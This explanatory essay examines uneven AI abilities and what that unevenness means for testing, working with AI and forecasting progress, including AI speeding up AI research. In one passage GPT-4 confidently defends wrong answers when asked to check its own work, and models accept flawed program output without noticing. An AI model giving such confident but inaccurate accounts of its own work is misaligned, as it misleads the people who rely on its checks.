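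Models did much better when they could write and run their own image-processing programs. Claude Fable 5 went from 3 correct answers to 43 and GPT-5.5 from 9 to 32, which reversed their ranking. A model's performance without tools can therefore be a poor guide to its performance with them, and anyone choosing between models should test them the way they will be used. The programs also made mistakes that the models failed to notice. On one maze, a program mistook a shadowed hedge for a path, and the model accepted the resulting route even though it had produced an image that showed the error.

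An image generator drew the final pictures, so they may differ from real photographs, although the human scores suggest that it did not change the correct answers. The benchmark's tasks were also chosen to expose one weakness and do not represent visual work in general. The results describe models available in July 2026 and may not hold for later ones. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that a model that codes well can also read a floor plan.

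### Testing each step of a job

Most jobs combine several kinds of task, so a single test of the whole job can be misleading. Suppose an AI system does five steps in a row, with 99% accuracy on four of them and 70% on the fifth. Its average accuracy per step is about 93%, but if errors are independent and nobody corrects them, it gets the whole job right only 67% of the time. If a person took over the weak step and did it perfectly, the success rate would rise to 96%. A firm can find the weak step by running the system on past cases with known answers and marking each step separately.

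The tests should cover even the steps that look too easy to need testing, and they should resemble the firm's real work, including its unusual cases. A handful of successes isn't enough, because even if a system gets 20 out of 20 right, its true error rate could be as high as 14% (at the usual 95% confidence level). A firm that switches models should also run its tests again, since the results apply only to the model tested. In the ActiveVision tests, the six models had few successes in common, and no question was solved by all six.

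### Centaurs, cyborgs and self-automators

People who know which steps an AI does well still have to decide how to share the work with it. A team including Ethan Mollick studied how 244 BCG consultants used GPT-4 on a business problem and identified three patterns, summarised in *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI* from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. "Centaurs", 14% of the group, kept control of the analysis and used AI for selected parts. One asked GPT-4 how to calculate a market's growth rate, then did the calculation in Excel. "Cyborgs", 60%, worked with GPT-4 throughout, breaking the problem into pieces, questioning its answers and asking it to try again. "Self-automators", 27%, gave GPT-4 the whole job in one or two prompts, and 44% of them handed in its answer unchanged.

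Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026) report in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* that centaurs were the most likely to reach the right answer. Centaurs and cyborgs both wrote more persuasive memos than self-automators. The researchers conclude that firms should encourage people to work as centaurs when accuracy matters most, and keep full delegation for routine tasks.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The consultants chose their own way of working, so the centaurs may have been more accurate because they were more careful or better at such problems to begin with. There were also only about 34 centaurs. The task, recommending a brand in a memo to a chief executive, matches the clothing company case on which GPT-4 tended to be wrong, so anyone who did the analysis without it had an advantage. On the shoe launch, where GPT-4 was strong, people who kept more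 of its text got better marks. The study supports working as a centaur on tasks where an AI is likely to mislead, but it is hard to know beforehand which tasks those are.

Candelon and colleagues also report that cyborgs built up skill with AI, centaurs deepened their knowledge of business, and self-automators gained neither. This is plausible, but a study of one task can't show how people's expertise changes over years.

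Some cyborgs asked GPT-4 to verify its own work and were convinced when it confidently defended a wrong answer. The ActiveVision models similarly failed to spot errors in their own programs' output. An AI's check of its own answer is weak evidence when the check needs the same ability that produced the mistake.

A reviewer does better to compare the conclusion with the original documents before judging the writing, since AI improved the writing of even the wrong memos in the BCG experiment. Candelon and colleagues likewise scored accuracy and persuasiveness separately. They add that a firm can't tell how carefully people check AI output by counting their edits, because people may leave a draft unchanged after long scrutiny or without reading it. Suggestions in an MIT Sloan article about the research include displays of how uncertain an answer is, and standard questions that make users stop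 and think before they start a conversation with an AI.

### Why people disagree about what AI can do

AI's reliability varies from task to task, which also helps explain why people who use it come to such different conclusions about it. In a post on X in October 2026, Karpathy divided the world's population into four groups by their experience of AI. According to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Лише п’ять тисяч людей у світі знають справжню силу ШІ* (2026), he said that about 6 billion people have barely used language models and 1 to 2 billion occasionally use free ones. He said that about 20 million use the best available models professionally for programming, mathematics and other technical work, and only about 5,000 have access to the strongest systems inside the laboratories.

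These are Karpathy's rough guesses, as 凤凰网 points out. The site compares them with a Microsoft report that 18.8% of people aged 15 to 64 used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026. That figure fits his claim that most people have little or no experience with generative AI, but it can't be used to confirm the sizes of the two smallest groups.

Karpathy gives three reasons why people disagree about what AI can do, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 in *刚刚，Karpathy警告：全人类对AI的认知正在彻底撕裂*. First, people bring problems of different sizes, and a question that takes a paragraph to answer reveals little about what a model can do with weeks of work. Second, models are strongest in valuable fields with checkable answers, so a programmer sees more progress than someone who wants advice or help with writing. Third, free users, paying users and laboratory staff use different models.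 In an earlier post from April 2026, Karpathy contrasted OpenAI's free voice mode, which got the car-wash question wrong, with its best paid coding agent, which could spend an hour reorganising a codebase. He thought people who had tried only one of these were talking past each other, since each group accurately described the product it had used.

His own opinion had changed quickly with experience. According to 凤凰网, in October 2025 he called much of the work of AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps using tools) "slop" and expected good ones to take about ten years. Two months later he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. By the time of the October 2026 post he worked at Anthropic, so he may well have seen systems that the public had not. His job also gave him a stake in the subject, and outsiders can't check what he says about unreleased models.

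Differences in access probably explain much of the disagreement, but they can't explain all of it. Zhang and colleagues tested leading models at their highest settings and found that they failed at tasks most people can do in half a minute. Someone with the best model could therefore reach either conclusion about AI, depending on whether they asked the model to rewrite a program or follow a rope.

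## What uneven ability means for forecasts

Forecasts can mislead when they treat an AI system's ability at one task as a guide to its ability at others. A reader may learn in the same week that a model has solved a famous problem in mathematics and that it can't follow a rope through a picture. Depending on which result they focus on, they might expect the model to do everything else soon or to be years from replacing anyone.

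Coey (2026) argues in *On Jaggedness* that how fast AI seems to progress depends largely on whether people watch its best or worst results. Progress looks rapid in the best results, which keep improving, and slow in the worst, because every model so far has made basic mistakes on some task. Either can be the right thing to watch. One correct proof settles a mathematical question, however many attempts failed before it, but for a chatbot that talks to millions of people, a single harmful conversation can matter more than a thousand good ones.

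A system's worst result, however, is a late signal for forecasting. By the time a very uneven system matches people at its weakest task, it will be far ahead of them at most others, and much of the economic change may already have happened. Coey calls waiting for the last weakness to disappear closer to the opposite of caution. The best result is also limited as a forecasting tool, because it shows what is possible on one kind of task but not how much other work is like it.

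### How small weaknesses hold up large jobs

Suppose a job takes a person 100 hours, and AI learns to do 90 hours' worth of it 100 times faster. Those 90 hours shrink to 0.9. People still need 10 hours for the rest, so the job now takes 10.9 hours and goes about 9 times faster. In general, if AI does a share p of the work s times faster and people do the rest at the old speed, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

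1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Improving AI at the tasks it already does would hardly shorten the job. If AI did its share 1,000 times faster, the job would still take just over 10 hours. But if it learned to do half of the remaining work at the original hundredfold speed, the job would take about 6 hours, and if it learned all of it, 1 hour. The last few tasks therefore affect the total time much more than their share of the hours suggests.

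Ethan Mollick applied this idea to jaggedness in *The Shape of AI*, a December 2025 essay in his newsletter One Useful Thing. His main example is a study in which GPT-4.1 reproduced and updated twelve Cochrane reviews, which are thorough summaries of medical research, in two days. The researchers estimated that the same work would take a person about 12 years. The model was more accurate than the human reviewers, but it could not open supplementary files or email scientists for unpublished data. These gaps caused less than 1% of the errors, but Mollick concludes that an expert still has to handle such cases. Some bottlenecks don't depend on AI's abilities at all. A drug that AI finds in a day still needs a clinical trial, and recruiting and monitoring patients takes as long as ever.

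Mollick expects progress to come in sudden jumps, because AI labs concentrate on whatever is limiting their systems. In 2025, models could already summarise a report well, but they had to build slides by writing code, and the slides were dull. Once Google's image generator could draw legible text, a model could produce each slide as a picture, and the summarising ability it had already had for a year became useful for making slides. Tomas Pueyo, whose view Mollick disputes, thinks AI is improving so fast that even its worst abilities will eventually surpass people's, so its relative weaknesses will stop mattering.

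A simple model in Coey's essay shows how a lurch can happen before the weakest ability reaches human level. As in the earlier five-step job, the success rates of the tasks multiply. Suppose a person succeeds at each of three tasks 80% of the time, while an AI system succeeds at two of them 99% of the time and at the third 30% of the time.

| Who does the work | Chance that all three tasks succeed |
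|---|---|
| Person alone | 51% |
| AI alone | 29% |
| AI does two tasks, person does the third | 78% |

If a firm can split the job, it gains a great deal from the AI straight away. If the tasks are too entangled to split, the firm keeps the person and the AI contributes nothing, despite being nearly perfect at two of the three tasks. But once the AI's weak ability rises above about 52%, the AI alone does better than the person alone, and the firm has reason to hand over the whole job. Because 52% is still well below the person's 80%, a forecaster who waited for the weak ability to reach human level would miss the change. Looking only at the two strong abilities would have led a forecaster to predict it too early.

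### How agents do at AI research

AI laboratories give their best agents a great deal of work, and success there could speed up the development of later models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report subtitled "The jagged frontier", estimates how often agents finish tasks from the company's researchers without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

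Success also varied widely by kind of task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates for August to mid-October of 79% for monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users. The 25% figure fits poorly with the idea that AI is always strong at checkable work, because laboratories train models more heavily on programming than on almost anything else. Code for serving models may be harder to check than a programming exercise, since it has to work with a large existing system, or the tasks may have been longer.

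OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate, which could affect the success rate a lot. For example, suppose agents succeeded at 23 of 100 tasks in March. If researchers then learned to recognise 50 of the failures in advance and kept those tasks for themselves, agents would succeed at 23 of 50, or 46%, without having improved. Researchers are unlikely to predict failures that well. They may also have started to delegate harder tasks of the same length, in which case the figures understate the improvement.

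The researchers value the agents. In a survey of 101 of them, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep access to the agents for three months. But in interviews they criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped to produce key insights.

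### The gap between training and real work

The journalist Timothy B. Lee expects unevenness to keep the economic effects small for some time. Lee (2026) borrows the term "sim-to-real gap" from robotics in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*. The term refers to the difference between a simulation and the world it imitates. The company Figure taught a robot to walk by trial and error in simulation, and the skill carried over to a real robot without changes. Hammering a nail is much harder to teach this way because a hammer, unlike a floor, shifts in the robot's hand. If the simulated friction is slightly wrong, the robot can learn a grip that fails on a real hammer.

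Lee thinks models can practise programming and mathematics in simulation, as robots can practise walking. A programming language follows the same exact rules in training as in use, and a proof that the checking program Lean accepts in training will almost certainly satisfy mathematicians too. Most other office work involves clients, colleagues and rivals, whose behaviour nobody can simulate well. Models can still learn such work from human examples or from mistakes on the job, but both methods are slower and more expensive than simulation. Lee therefore doubts that AI will cause the mass disruption many people expect in law, architecture or sales in 2027 or 2028. He adds that the mass unemployment people predicted has not happened even in software.

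Lee's argument goes beyond the point about verifiable rewards, because it explains how a model can do well on a checkable exercise and then fail at the job the exercise was meant to represent. It is weaker as a forecast of dates, because Lee gives no measure of how faithful a simulation has to be, and office work may need less fidelity than hammering. A lawyer's research and drafting, for instance, depend much less on other people's reactions than a negotiation does. Firms could also reorganise jobs to separate the parts AI can do, as Coey expects.

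### How quickly weaknesses disappear

Language models' progress in mathematics is the best argument against expecting any particular weakness to last. Four years ago, as Lee recalls, models struggled with basic arithmetic, and in 2026 they solved some of the field's hardest problems. But mathematics is one of his clearest examples of a small gap between training and use. The progress therefore shows how fast AI can improve under good conditions, but it doesn't show how common those conditions are.

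METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks progress across a range of technical work by measuring a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. Forecasters have tended to underestimate time horizons. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January 2026 that the longest time horizon on software tasks would be 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated a new model's time horizon at about 12 hours, up from about five, although the uncertainty ran from 5 to 66 hours because the test had few tasks that long.

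In November 2026, METR published new results on longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), under a title that also calls these capabilities harder to measure. Recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information. The models did much worse when the work required judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

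A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold in a year. Suppose that on some other kind of work, models can only manage tasks a hundredth as long. If that horizon doubles at the same rate, it will reach today's level on METR's tasks in two years. If it doubles once a year, that will take more than six and a half years. A long-range forecast therefore depends less on the size of today's gap than on whether the weak abilities improve as fast as the strong ones.

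METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives some evidence that horizons grow in similar ways across fields. It says that follow-up work found similar exponential trends in other fields, starting from different levels, and that horizons across all valuable work probably differ by several orders of magnitude. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is less optimistic, based on company data. He compares the lengths of task that models complete 80% of the time and finds that benchmark-based estimates are 33 times the real figure inside OpenAI and 41 times the real figure inside Google. At METR's rate of growth, a 33-fold gap would be a delay of only 18 months. But Naam also finds that the horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts, so the gap was widening. His benchmark figures are converted from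 a general index of ability, not measured on long tasks, and changes in delegation affect the OpenAI data, so a few months of it can't settle the matter.

### What a single scale hides

The general index that Naam's estimates start from is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number for each model. A plain average would be misleading because some benchmarks are harder than others and few models have taken all of them. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, instead uses item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a. A model's expected score is then

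1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. If the same models score 80% on one benchmark and 40% on another, the second must be harder. These shared models put both benchmarks on one scale, so a new model tested only on the second can still be placed on that scale. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50%, one at 160 should score 73%, and one at 170 should score 88%.

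This makes it possible to follow progress over years, even after models reach the top score on older tests. But if two benchmarks both have that difficulty and steepness, a model that scores 50% on both gets an index of 150, and so does a model that scores 88% on one and 12% on the other. The index doesn't show whether a model's ability is even or jagged, which the profiles proposed by Morris and colleagues are meant to show. A high index also doesn't mean that a model has surpassed people at everything, since some tests, such as ActiveVision, are easy for people but very hard for models.

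Forecasts also depend on the mix of benchmarks behind them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress may not have sped up on work whose answers are harder to check. A forecast that extrapolates a trend in "general capability" may mostly be extrapolating progress in those two subjects.

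A similar ambiguity affects forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people across most intellectual work. In April 2025, Mollick suggested a compromise (quoted in Willison, 2025). He called the best models of the time a form of "Jagged AGI" because they exceeded people in enough areas to change how people work, but were unreliable enough that users often needed expertise to know where to trust them. In the example from Morris and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro was above the human average when its two test results were combined, but well below it on the visual puzzles. On those tests, it would meet a definition of AGI based on average performance but not one that requires human level on each test. On real work, forecasters using these two definitions could predict dates years apart, even if they agreed on every measurement.

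The gaps in ability that separate these definitions have also changed. Mathematics was outside the frontier for a long time, but by December 2025 Mollick considered it well inside, while models' ability to remember and learn from new tasks had barely improved. Someone who predicted in 2023 which of AI's weaknesses would last would have been wrong about some of them.

### The case for very fast progress

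The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the remaining weaknesses could disappear soon because AI is starting to speed up its own development. Its forecast relies heavily on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as in the past on clearly defined tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, describes the measure as progress on the ECI, so it has the ECI's blind spots. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but it did not run a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

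From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI has sped up progress to about 1.7 times what it would otherwise be. In their model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 had been less than 4%. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI do its research alone than have the best human researchers work without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

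Lifland and colleagues used several methods, most of which extend a recent trend. Extending researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028, and extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated gives late 2027. Their full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7 figure, gives a median of February 2027. The methods draw on much of the same recent evidence from one company, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Lifland and colleagues also say that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt that any would change the main conclusions.

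The weakest link is what they call research taste, the ability to choose promising experiments and directions. In the typical run of their model that fits METR's estimate, AI had already matched a median human researcher at this by September 2026. Complaints from OpenAI's researchers and the useless test designs that models produced for METR suggest that AI was worse than that. If so, the recent acceleration may have come mainly from faster coding and experiments, which can't speed up research indefinitely if people still have to choose what to try.

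Lee and the AI Futures Project could both be right for a while. AI research is done largely on computers and produces many measurable results, so AI might automate it years before it can do a salesperson's job. Their forecasts conflict once an automated laboratory has had time to work on AI's remaining weaknesses. The AI Futures Project expects the laboratory to find ways round them quickly, whereas Lee's argument implies that it would still need slow and costly experience of the real world.

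### What would tell the two cases apart

The most useful evidence would come from giving each new generation of agents the same real tasks. OpenAI could keep a sample of the work its researchers delegated in March 2026, including the failures, and privately test later agents on it. Changes in what researchers choose to delegate would then not affect the result. If success on serving code rose as fast as success on monitoring, unevenness would mostly mean that agents learn some tasks later than others. If success approached 100% in the easy categories but stayed near 25% in the hard ones, benchmark trends would be a poor guide to when AI can do whole jobs.

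Repeating METR's judgement tests would help for the same reason. If a model began to design useful tests without special training, that would be evidence that judgement improves along with other abilities. Lee's view would gain support if laboratories first had to build a training exercise for each such task.

The speed of AI research should also become informative during 2027. By the bottleneck formula, a speed-up of 1.7 means at most 59% of the work can still be going at the old speed, but it doesn't show whether the eventual limit on the speed-up is 2 or 20. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that the acceleration so far rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later. The AI Futures forecast requires the speed-up to keep growing. If it levelled off at 2 or 3 while agents did more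 and more of the work, the likely cause would be some part of research that AI can't accelerate.

Employment in other professions will be harder to interpret. Rapid automation of legal or sales work in 2027 would count strongly against Lee. Slow change would be weaker evidence for him, because regulation, contracts and habit could hold back adoption even if the models could do the work.
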